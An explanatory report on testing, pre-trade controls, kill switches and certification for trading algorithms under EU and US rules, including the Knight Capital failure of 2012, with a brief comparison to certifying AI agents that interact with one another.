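# Testing rules for trading algorithms and what they show about certifying AI agents that interact

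## How trading algorithms are tested, limited and switched off

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments, deciding at least one feature of each order, such as its timing, price or size. For more than a decade, regulators have required firms that run these programs to test them before use, limit the orders they can send and be able to stop them. Regulators are concerned about harm from single faulty programs and from interaction failure, which arises from how several systems respond to each other, even though each may work as designed.

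People who evaluate AI agents now face the same problem. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to plan and act in repeated steps. As agents with different owners begin to buy, sell and negotiate with one another, evaluators need to know whether testing an agent alone predicts how it will behave among others. The long record of algorithmic trading provides evidence on this question.

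The legal definition of algorithmic trading is broad. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities markets authority, a trader who approves every order by hand may still be trading algorithmically, because a program has worked out the price or quantity. The definition excludes programs that only pass orders to an exchange or alert a trader to an opportunity.

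### The path of an order

*The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) uses records from a large American broker, covering 961 institutions and four widely used algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The average order, such as a fund manager's decision to buy one company's shares, was worth $287,000.

The manager enters the order into the fund's order management system, which tracks holdings and cash and may merge the order with a colleague's for the same share. After the fund's compliance checks, the order moves to a second system that shows market data and sends orders to brokers. Nearly everyone in the chain uses one message format, FIX, so a field for price or quantity has the same meaning at every firm.

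The broker receives the instruction as a parent order and assigns it to an execution algorithm. This program's sole purpose is to carry out the trade as well as possible, and the BIS, which serves central banks, distinguishes it from market-making and opportunistic algorithms on that basis. It splits the parent into many small child orders, because one large order would use up the best offers and drive up the price the fund pays. In Beason and Wahal's data, the average parent took 84 minutes to complete, and its size equalled 4.8% of all trading in the share during that time. The 2.3 million parents produced more than 300 million children, or roughly 130 each. The algorithm sets each child's price, how long it stays open and whether other traders can see it. It also alternates between patient phases, when its orders wait for a seller, and aggressive phases, when it pays the seller's price.

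Before a child order leaves the broker, automatic checks compare it with preset limits. The order then goes to a trading venue, an exchange or similar platform that matches buyers with sellers. More than half of the world's markets do this with an order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders ranked by price and time. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. The highest price any buyer offers is $1.50, and the lowest any seller will take is $1.53. A trader sends an order to sell four lots at $1.47 or higher. Two lots sell at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48, and the best remaining bid is $1.48. That bid is two cents lower than before, without any news about the company, because the order was for more lots than buyers wanted at $1.50.

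An unmatched order stays in the book until another trader takes it or someone cancels it. Reports of completed trades go back along the same chain to the fund.

### The instruments regulators use

Regulators and venues intervene at different points on this path. Two of their tools, conformance tests and test environments, apply before an algorithm goes into use.

A conformance test checks that an algorithm exchanges messages correctly with a venue's systems. CME Group, the Chicago futures exchange operator, publishes its tests, and its *Order Cancellation Test* is typical. The client's system submits an order, receives confirmation, asks to cancel the order and receives notice that the order has been cancelled. The system then submits another order and again asks to cancel. This time the exchange reports the cancellation as pending, then reports that the whole order has traded, and finally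 rejects the request to cancel. A program that assumed the cancellation had succeeded would now own contracts missing from its records. The test catches this kind of bookkeeping error, but it doesn't assess whether the order was sensible to send.

A test environment, or sandbox, lets a firm try out an algorithm on systems kept separate from live trading. CME Group's *Client Application Testing and Certification* describes one environment that mirrors the current live system and another where new functions appear six to eight weeks before launch. Clients can ask the exchange to inject market data so that they have something to trade against. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU trading venues to offer their members either a realistic simulation that includes disorderly conditions or dummy securities for test trades.

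Firms also build their own test environments, which vary considerably. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their algorithms on invented scenarios, some on data from past periods of market stress, and some on both. Firms that had bought an algorithm from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulation. The regulator found that some of the testing was unsophisticated or covered too narrow a range of market conditions.

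Pre-trade controls act at each order. They are automatic checks that can stop an order before it reaches the venue, and the usual set has five members:

- a price collar, which rejects orders priced too far from the market
- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum volume for an order
- a limit on the number of messages
- a throttle that pauses a strategy after a set number of repeated executions

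A trader cannot override a hard block, but a soft block is only a warning, which a tired trader may click through. When a program slices a large parent order into smaller child orders, a loop can make it send thousands of child orders that are each within the limit, so ESMA expects firms to check the parent, the children and the running total. Many of the firms in the British review placed these controls on an internal server to stop any order in breach before it left the firm. Trading venues also run their own controls.

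In an emergency, a firm can use its kill functionality, which traders commonly call a kill switch, to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's rulebook for firms that trade by algorithm, links this power to a duty to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, because a firm that cannot tell them apart can only cancel everything. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. Venues can also cancel a member's orders or impose a circuit breaker, which pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far.

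Algorithm registration requires a firm to list an algorithm or obtain approval for it, often with an identifier attached to its orders. Where approval is required, the firm must get it before using the algorithm, but much of registration's value comes when investigators later need to know whose program did what. A British provision headed *Identification of the relevant parties* requires venues to record, for every order, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. India has gone further towards registering the algorithms themselves. A 2025 circular from its securities regulator, SEBI, titled *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, separates "white box" execution algorithms from "black box" algorithms, whose logic is undisclosed, and places extra requirements on the black box ones.

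### What a test can establish

A tester may want to know three different things about a trading algorithm: whether it connects properly, whether it behaves as specified on given inputs, and whether it behaves acceptably when others respond to it.

Conformance tests check how an algorithm connects to a trading venue. To check its behaviour on given inputs, a firm feeds it prices from a turbulent day, real or invented, and compares its orders with the specification. This will expose a program that doubles its orders when prices fall or freezes when data stop arriving. But the prices are fixed before the test begins, so the algorithm's orders have no effect on them.

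Suppose a delivery robot in an office corridor moves to the window side when something blocks its way, and back to the wall side if it is still blocked. Its makers test it against parked trolleys, and it gets past every time. Then the office buys a second one. When the two robots meet, both move to the window side, find the way still blocked, and move back to the wall side, repeating this until someone moves one of them. The tests with parked trolleys could not have revealed this problem.

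The trial with trolleys was an isolated test, in which nothing else adapts to what the tested system does. Putting two robots in the corridor makes it an interaction test, in which other systems respond to the tested one. In trading, the most common isolated test is a market replay, which feeds an algorithm recorded market data. An interactive simulation is an interaction test that places the algorithm in an artificial market whose simulated traders react to it.

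Real markets react even to very small orders. Beason and Wahal measured prices in the ten seconds after an algorithm placed a child order. Prices moved by about 0.02% after aggressive orders and by 0.0084% after passive orders, which only join the queue and may never trade. Part of that movement might have happened anyway, since algorithms choose when to place orders. Even so, a replay of past market data cannot include any reaction to an order that nobody sent at the time. The omission hardly matters for one small order, but a parent order is split into over a hundred child orders, and other firms' algorithms are reading the same order book.

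Regulators have known about this gap since at least 2018. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets*, published that year, lists as good practice a "dynamic" test environment in which a firm checks both how its strategy copes with market disruption and whether the strategy, combined with other trading, makes the disruption worse. It lists as poor practice tests that measure only operational efficiency, such as profit and loss or performance against a benchmark.

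Interaction tests also have a weakness, because their results depend on which other traders the tester includes. Brokers keep their algorithms' designs secret, so a firm that builds an artificial market has to guess how its rivals' algorithms behave. Small pilot trades in the live market, which the FCA saw firms use before full deployment, avoid this guesswork because the other traders are real. But pilots are deliberately small, so the other traders have little to respond to. A firm may learn from a pilot that its algorithm works in live conditions, but very little about what happens when it trades at full size on a bad day.

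### Certification, and why AI agents come into it

The value of a certificate depends on who issues it, what it covers, under which conditions it applies and how long it is valid.

CME Group uses an automated tool to certify that a client's system handles messages reliably and recovers when something abnormal happens to those messages. The functional tests run under light load, with at most ten transactions a second. Borsa Italiana, the Milan exchange, requires a new certificate when a customer changes software that interacts with the exchange's interfaces, when the exchange upgrades its own system, or when a venue asks for one. If none of these happens for a year, the customer confirms by email that nothing has changed.

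None of this covers an algorithm's effect on the market. EU venues require members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading, and to explain how they did so. The European Commission lets venues accept this declaration without checking whether the method was adequate or what the test found. The exchange therefore confirms that the program connects, but can rely on the firm's word that it will do no harm when trading alongside others, which is much harder to establish.

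Certificates also become outdated, because an algorithm needs a new test after a material change, meaning a modification large enough to alter its behaviour or risk. ESMA says that retraining a machine-learning component should prompt a new test, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change.

ESMA notes that some firms already use advanced techniques, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that a conventional algorithm acts on, often with no human in between. A full AI agent has more freedom to choose its actions. Asked to restock an office, it might search for suppliers, write to several of them, negotiate, place an order and follow up on a late delivery, choosing each step based on the result of the last. If the suppliers also use agents, the outcome depends on how the agents respond to each other, as it does when two algorithms trade in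 the same order book. The trading record is relevant evidence because firms tested their programs under legal obligation, ran them in markets alongside other traders' programs, and in several cases left investigators enough data to reconstruct what went wrong.

The comparison between trading algorithms and AI agents has at least two large limits. First, a trading venue's operator enforces common rules and can suspend a member or halt the market, whereas two AI agents may interact by email with nobody in charge. Second, trading involves a much narrower set of actions. As Gould and colleagues point out, traders in an order book only submit or cancel orders, and every order has a price and a size that a machine can compare with a limit. An AI agent can write messages, run code, open accounts and make promises, and nobody knows how to set a comparable limit on a promise. A control that works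 well in trading may therefore not work for agents. But if isolated tests miss important behaviour even in an order book, there is little reason to expect them to do better in a less restricted setting.

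## The European Union's rule that every trading algorithm be tested before use

The European Union requires investment firms to test their trading algorithms before using them. The duty comes from the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. A companion regulation, 2017/584, known as RTS 7, covers trading venues. Britain kept both when it left the EU. Its regulator, the FCA, reviewed ten firms' compliance with RTS 6 in 2025, and in July 2026 it proposed moving the British RTS 7 into its own rulebook. The final policy is expected in the first half of 2027, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026).

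The duty covers all trading algorithms except those that only choose what to buy or sell and whose orders people carry out manually. The European Commission reasoned that testing requirements should depend on how much an algorithm could affect the fair and orderly functioning of the market.

### The steps before an algorithm trades

Before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, a firm must set out how it will develop and test it. Someone whom senior management has chosen must authorise the deployment. The firm's methods have to ensure that the algorithm:

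- does not behave in an unintended manner
- complies with the firm's obligations under the regulation
- complies with the rules and systems of the venues where it will trade
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working effectively in stressed markets, and can be switched off if necessary

Most of this list concerns the algorithm itself, and a firm can check much of it with fixed inputs. It is harder to test whether an algorithm will contribute to disorderly trading, because that also depends on the rest of the market. Suppose an algorithm is designed to sell 500 shares each time the price falls by 1%, and it does so in a test. Whether it contributes to disorder still depends on how many other programs sell on the same signal and on who is still buying.

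The firm must also run a conformance test to check that the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic (the rules for pairing buyers with sellers) and processes the venue's data correctly. Firms run the test when they join a venue, when the venue materially changes its systems, and before they deploy or materially update an algorithm.

The FCA found that most of the ten firms ran the required conformance tests, and some ran many more than the venue asked for, but others had poorly defined procedures and so kept poor records. A more awkward problem, described in industry responses in ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), is that firms sometimes have to write a special version of their software just for a certification test, so the certified program differs slightly from the one that trades.

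The firm must test for the remaining aims, including that the algorithm not contribute to disorderly trading, in an environment separate from its live systems. It may build its own environment or use one from a venue, a vendor or the broker that gives it access to the market, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. Separation protects the market from experiments, and ESMA defended it when some firms asked for a looser boundary. But it also means that, unless someone simulates a market, the firm must test whether its algorithm will contribute to disorder in an environment with no other traders.

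Tests in these environments can show whether an algorithm behaves as specified on given inputs, but their quality varies between firms. Some firms in the FCA's review put considerable resources into simulation, ran tests even when nothing had changed, and added each new episode of market stress to their data soon after it happened. Others used unsophisticated simulations or tested without a formal written policy.

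The British review also found that some firms tested mainly for operational effectiveness and examined conduct risk, such as the risk of manipulative trading, more closely only in their surveillance after trades had taken place. The FCA had already named conduct risk as an area for improvement in its 2018 review. Surveillance can catch a harmful pattern, but by then other traders have dealt at the affected prices.

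The last step before live trading is controlled deployment. The firm limits how many securities the algorithm trades and on how many venues, the positions it can build up, and the price, value and number of its orders. The European Commission wants these limits to be cautious, and the monitoring more intensive, even for an algorithm that has already succeeded on another venue. The ten British firms introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, and many reviewed a well-established algorithm as they would a new one when they took it to a new market.

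Controlled deployment is the only one of these steps in which other traders can respond to the algorithm, so only this step directly tests whether it behaves acceptably among them. The small limits set for this step also keep other traders' responses small. RTS 6 does not specify when a firm may raise the limits or what it should first observe in the market.

### Checks and controls during trading

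Each year the firm must review its algorithms, approval procedures, plans for handling failures and overall compliance. The risk management department writes a validation report, internal auditors check it, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The review can reveal that a firm skipped a test or ignored a result, but it adds no new evidence on how an algorithm behaves, either alone or among other algorithms.

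Regulators have made uneven use of firms' self-assessments. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020), the consultation paper that opened its review, noted that only a minority of national regulators asked firms for their self-assessments, and that the free format made them hard to compare. In Britain, the FCA found that their quality had improved since 2018, but that some firms had left out whole topics, such as IT outsourcing.

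The annual review includes stress tests, in which the firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months and at twice its highest trading volume. ESMA regards the message test as relatively straightforward. The trading volume test is more complex because it covers the whole cycle from creating an order to processing the completed trade, and for this test ESMA asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

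These tests mainly measure whether the firm's systems can handle a given load. Doubling the number of messages does not reproduce how other traders change their orders in a crisis. The six-month window can also make the test too easy, because after a calm half-year the peak to be doubled is low. Some firms asked ESMA to let them choose more realistic scenarios, such as the volatile markets of early 2020.

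RTS 6 also requires kill functionality, which must cover clients' orders as well as the firm's own. A firm can test in isolation whether this works. But the regulation's article on business continuity also requires the firm to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, and that depends on everyone else in the market. If the algorithm was placing a large share of the buy orders, sellers will suddenly find fewer buyers when it stops. A trial in a test environment can show that the orders disappear, but not how the market will react.

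Pre-trade controls and execution throttles limit the damage from problems that testing missed, but they don't help answer any of the three test questions. Once a throttle has disabled the trading system, only a designated member of staff can turn it back on. Price collars must apply over a period of time as well as to each order, which helps when a long run of individually reasonable orders pushes the price in one direction. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

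Some of these controls do take account of the wider market. Firms must adjust their risk limits as prices and liquidity change, because the same order moves the price further when few others are trading. In its 2026 guidance, which followed a 2024 supervisory exercise on pre-trade controls, ESMA says it is good practice for firms to measure the impact of their own orders during the trading day and update the controls to match. A firm that does this observes how others respond to its algorithm, but it does so in the live market, with real money, after testing has ended.

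Firms must also watch their algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading, including across different markets. The trader in charge does this alongside a risk control function that does not report to the trader.

### What venues provide and what members certify

Under RTS 7, the venue must provide an environment for conformance testing, and its members must use it. The tests cover basic functions such as submitting, changing and cancelling orders, as well as recovery when the connection drops, the market data stop, or trading resumes after a suspension. The venue reports the results only to the member concerned.

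The venue must also provide facilities for testing against disorderly trading, but members may test elsewhere. They must certify that they have tested for this and explain how, and the venue may accept the certification without checking it. Using the venue's facilities is therefore compulsory only for the easier of the two tests. Even the duty to explain has had limited effect, since a number of investment firms seemed unaware of it when ESMA consulted them. It appears only in RTS 7, which firms tend to regard as a regulation for venues.

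The testing facilities can be modest, because the European Commission accepts dummy securities in place of a realistic simulation. A firm can safely send orders for a dummy security, but unless someone else is trading it, the order book contains nothing that could become disorderly.

In the preamble to RTS 7, the Commission narrows the disorder test further by explaining that its purpose is to examine how the algorithm reacts to conditions that may create a disorderly market. A market replay can show this using only data from a turbulent day. But the certificate also covers the algorithm's effect on the market, so a firm could follow the preamble faithfully and still have no evidence about whether its algorithm makes a turbulent day worse.

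Venues have stronger powers once trading begins. They assess each member's compliance once a year, looking more closely at those whose trading could do more damage, and can suspend members or end their membership. They must monitor orders in real time, member by member and in total, and generate alerts within five seconds. No single firm can see all the orders, so the venue is much better placed than its members to notice many algorithms trading in the same direction.

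### ESMA's review of the test facilities

In its 2020 consultation, ESMA distinguished behavioural testing from stress and conformance tests, which it saw no need to change. It used "behavioural testing" to mean checking whether an algorithm acts as intended, avoids contributing to disorder, keeps working under stress and can be switched off. ESMA found "no convergence in how the testing of disorderly trading conditions is done". One reason was that nobody had defined "disorderly trading conditions". Early drafts of RTS 6 and RTS 7 had contained a definition, but the drafters removed it to avoid confusion.

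The regulator proposed to define disorderly trading conditions as those that compromise the fair, orderly and transparent execution of trades. It also considered issuing guidance that behavioural tests should focus on how the algorithm and the market interact, and in particular should detect whether the algorithm amplifies price movements unrelated to real economic value. Firms would then have needed a test in which prices respond to the algorithm's trades, because an algorithm cannot affect recorded prices.

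In the responses, which ESMA summarised in 2021, most respondents considered the existing facilities fit for purpose, but most also wanted improvements. These views are consistent if the purpose is conformance testing. Some respondents said that venues' environments suited only conformance and connectivity tests, simple algorithms and some stress testing, and could rarely support a robust test of disorderly conditions. A large group said that the environments did not represent real trading well enough, and asked for better data, the same message capacity as the live system, simulations of particular stressful dates, and orders from others to trade against. One respondent argued that venues should let firms' algorithms interact with other algorithms as well as replaying historical data.

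Exchanges and investment firms disagreed about who should fix this. The exchanges said that only the firm can test its own algorithm and certify that it is sound, and that a venue should provide a test environment and ask the firm for confirmation. Many investment firms replied that the venue should simulate its own market because it knows that market best. Other firms wanted to keep the work themselves, because a realistic test of a strategy often involves several venues and data sources at once, which no single exchange can reproduce. Both sides had a point, since the exchange sees everyone's orders on its own market while the firm knows which markets its algorithm connects.

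Many in the industry saw little need for tougher rules. FESE (2021), the federation of European exchanges, listed testing requirements among the mechanisms that had proved efficient. Other respondents said that algorithmic trading firms had caused no major problems in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when prices swung violently. This evidence is useful because it comes from a real crisis, but testing was not the only protection at work. Circuit breakers on EU venues responded to about 2,400 events in the second week of March 2020 and 4,000 in the third, compared with a long-term weekly average of around 150. The episode therefore does not show whether trading stayed orderly because the algorithms were well tested, because venues kept pausing it, or both.

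ESMA dropped the definition. It concluded that firms had managed without one, and that any wording might miss risks from new kinds of algorithm. It proposed instead to amend RTS 6 so that tests must ensure certain outcomes, such as no contribution to excess volatility, while each firm decides how to run the tests. This would make results easier to compare, at least in what firms had tested for. ESMA left the drafting to a later review.

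### When an algorithm needs a new test

A duty to test every algorithm also requires agreement on what counts as one algorithm and when a changed algorithm counts as a new one. ESMA addressed both questions in its briefing of 26 February 2026, which guides national regulators and does not bind firms. The briefing describes an algorithm as a set of computer instructions that decides at least one feature of an order on its own. A strategy is the decision logic that one or more algorithms carry out for a particular aim, such as profiting from price differences between markets. It must also produce observable trading behaviour, so that supervisors can connect market events with the logic that caused them.

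The definitions matter because without them, firms may count their strategies in incompatible ways. One firm might treat its activity across many securities and venues as a single strategy, while another claims to have thousands. One test may have to cover very different kinds of trading if a firm counts too few strategies, and supervisors cannot tell which results matter if it counts too many.

Any material change requires a new test, and the briefing lists six kinds of change that should make a firm consider retesting:

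| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity |
| Execution | Order types, the slicing of orders, routing |
| Scope | New securities, venues or asset classes |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, alert triggers, the logic of the kill switch |
| External dependencies | Data feeds, outside providers, access arrangements |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components |

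For each material change, RTS 6 requires the firm to record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. This works well for a programmer's edit but less well for a model that the firm adjusts every night, because the small recalibrations that ESMA warns about can add up to a material change without anyone noticing. The briefing sets no numerical threshold for when they do. A firm could catch such gradual changes by comparing today's model with the version it last tested, as well as with yesterday's. Some of the firms in the FCA's review looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, though others had not clearly documented what counted as a material change.

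Every item on the list concerns the algorithm, the firm's own arrangements or the systems it depends on. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits changes in the other traders. If three competitors start using a similar strategy, or a large buyer leaves the market, the same code may affect prices very differently. That alone does not trigger a retest. The annual self-assessment or real-time monitoring might detect the difference, but neither requires the firm to repeat its behavioural tests against a new set of traders.

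A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible under RTS 6, and ESMA expects its contracts to give it enough information to show that it complies. The FCA's review found that some firms relying on a vendor's algorithms and simulation tests lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the product. Firms told ESMA that intellectual property protections kept them from getting the code and data they needed for testing, so they may be unable to fix this on their own. Several customers may also run the same product in the same market, and none of them can test what the copies do together.

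The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, does little to fill these gaps. It requires strict assessments before high-risk systems reach the market, but its list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed annually, does not currently include AI-based algorithmic trading. Transparency duties may apply if a system is meant to interact directly with people. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals specifically with AI, so ESMA relies on their existing provisions. It says supervisors should check that a firm's self-assessment takes its use of AI into account. It also concludes that algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms operate. That may be hard to achieve, since compliance staff at some of the British firms lacked the technical knowledge to challenge even the algorithms they already had.

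### The case for letting firms choose their own tests

RTS 6 therefore requires a result about the market but lets each firm choose the environment in which it tests for that result. One good reason for this is proportionality. A firm that uses one simple program to buy shares for its clients poses much less danger than a firm that continuously quotes prices on a dozen exchanges, and a test that suits one would be excessive or useless for the other. Respondents to ESMA's consultation made this argument repeatedly and added that no single description of disorder would fit every type of security.

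Secrecy also makes it hard to test how competitors' algorithms interact. The most realistic test would run their actual algorithms together before any of them went live. But a trading strategy loses value once rivals can predict it, and a shared test would let them probe it repeatedly at no risk. Firms would probably submit simplified versions or decline to take part.

A convincing artificial market is also expensive, because it needs detailed data, constant updating and staff to maintain it. A small firm that had to build one might stop developing its own algorithms. Exchanges could share the expense by providing the environment, but some already charge for access to their test systems, and respondents warned that these fees could discourage members from testing.

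The rule's strict wording partly makes up for the looseness of the method. Because the firm remains fully responsible, it has a reason to test beyond the minimum. This incentive is strongest when a single faulty program causes the harm and investigators can identify it. It is weaker for interaction failure, where each firm may be able to show that its own algorithm worked as intended, and where much of the loss falls on other people.

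These arguments support letting firms choose how they test, but they are less convincing as reasons for accepting a firm's declaration without examining its test results. Proportionality cannot explain all the differences between firms, because the FCA found significant variation in sophistication and compliance even after allowing for the nature, scale and complexity of their trading. Secrecy does not rule out every common test either. An exchange could build its own simulated traders and run each member's algorithm against them separately, without showing any firm's strategy to a competitor. The quality of the test would depend on the simulated traders, but every algorithm would face the same ones.

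Comparing the results would still require agreement on what to measure, such as how much further prices fall with the algorithm than without it. ESMA's 2026 briefing defines an algorithm, a strategy and a material change, but not disorderly trading. A firm that replays one turbulent day and a firm that simulates hundreds of traders who react can give their exchange the same certificate.

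## The US market access rule and the Knight Capital failure of 2012

The United States relies mainly on checking orders, whereas the EU requires firms to test their algorithms. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires the broker that connects to a trading venue to check every order before sending it. The rule's text does not mention algorithms, and the requirement applies whether a program or a person produced the order.

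Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, was subject to this rule. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. On 1 August, old code on one of the firm's servers began sending millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

### What the rule requires of brokers

A hedge fund that is not a member of an exchange can trade there electronically by using a broker's identifier. Its orders usually pass through the broker's systems first. By 2010, however, some brokers were letting clients send orders straight to the exchange without any checks, which was known as naked or unfiltered access. This let clients trade faster and keep their strategies confidential, but the broker remained legally responsible for trading that it might not know about. Some brokers relied on their clients' assurances that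 suitable controls were in place.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 each, 1,000 times a second. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The rule therefore requires automatic checks before an order reaches the venue, which ended naked access.

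The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), gives a broker these main duties:

- to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- to reject orders that appear erroneous, because their price or size is outside set limits (singly or over a short period) or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders
- to block orders that break other trading rules, restrict its systems to authorised people, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades
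- to review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year and document the review
- to have its chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. It may delegate some of the regulatory checks to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better, but it remains responsible for them. The rule sets no numerical thresholds. It requires controls to be "reasonably designed", and each broker must work out what that means for its own business.

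A capital threshold has an advantage over a test because it does not depend on predicting how an algorithm will behave. It blocks an order that would exceed the limit, whether the cause is a bug, a typing mistake or an unexpected response by other traders' algorithms, so it is useful against some interaction failures that a test would miss. But it limits the broker's own financial exposure, not the combined effect of orders from many brokers.

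The SEC was concerned about wider disruption. It had proposed the rule in January 2010, and by the time of adoption it could cite the sudden fall in American markets that May as an example of how quickly a shock can spread. The rule tries to prevent such disruption by keeping errors out of the market. It does not require brokers to study how other traders would respond to an error that got through.

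Most of the rule applied to share trading from 14 July 2011. The SEC (2011) postponed the credit and capital thresholds, eventually until 30 November, to give brokers more time to develop and test their controls.

### How the failure happened

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes the failure in detail. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

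The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order router, which received parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to trading venues. Knight was updating the router because a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders was due to start on 1 August 2012.

Knight intended the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg had no working mechanism to stop sending child orders once a parent order was complete.

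The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Setting it to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had only the old code.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did. Installing the code in stages was sensible, but it probably gave no warning of the mistake, because orders for the new programme would not arrive until 1 August.

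At about 8:01 that morning, pre-market orders caused an internal system to start sending e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this information to the router.

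Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss on these positions threatened Knight's ability to meet its capital requirements.

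Because of Knight's trades, some other traders got worse prices during those 45 minutes than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the volume.

None of Knight's controls could stop these orders. The firm capped the limit price on a parent order at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but the cap did not apply to orders, including the 212, that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits or send alerts, and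 ran late when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where it was coming from, because the account held positions from several sources.

### What the certificate had checked

Knight began assessing its controls before the rule took effect. Compliance staff consulted the business and technology units, listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the risk monitor could not block an order.

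This kind of inventory can reveal a broken control but not a missing one. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, so there was no such check to list or test.

Later reviews had similar gaps. The written description of Knight's controls at first omitted an electronic trading group that produced a significant share of the firm's orders, and reviewers spent much of their time correcting the document before they could evaluate the controls. Staff also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only confirm that it existed.

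An earlier loss could have prompted a broader review. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, its lead market-making desk, which continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, was still using the test data to generate automated quotes for the live market. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million as a result.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These steps made the same accident less likely, but the firm did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons, and it still had no way to detect that a system was relying on stale data. The episode also shows that a test can create a risk if the firm does not fully separate testing from live trading. The EU rules later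 required this separation.

In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The rule requires a statement that the controls and procedures themselves comply, so the SEC treated the certificate as defective. It also found that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. The chief executive believed that the certificate confirmed compliance, as did eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements with a similar error.

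Better wording would therefore have changed little, because the chief executive would have certified, sincerely but wrongly, that the controls complied. More seriously, nobody preparing the certificate had examined how the router could fail. When the SEC announced the case, Daniel Hawke, the head of its market abuse unit, said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm (SEC, 2013). A firm can answer these questions without knowing which fault will occur. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

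### Checks that could have prevented the loss

A second technician comparing the eight servers could have noticed that one lacked the new code. According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring this check could have averted the event. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that the counter no longer worked. If staff had treated the e-mails as alerts, they could have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened.

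An output check would have helped even if all of these had failed. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further buying for that order is a mistake. A program can detect this by comparing the two totals, and it needs no information about Power Peg or the server that didn't receive the new code. The check can therefore catch faults that nobody has foreseen, which is necessary in a control that backs up an imperfect test.

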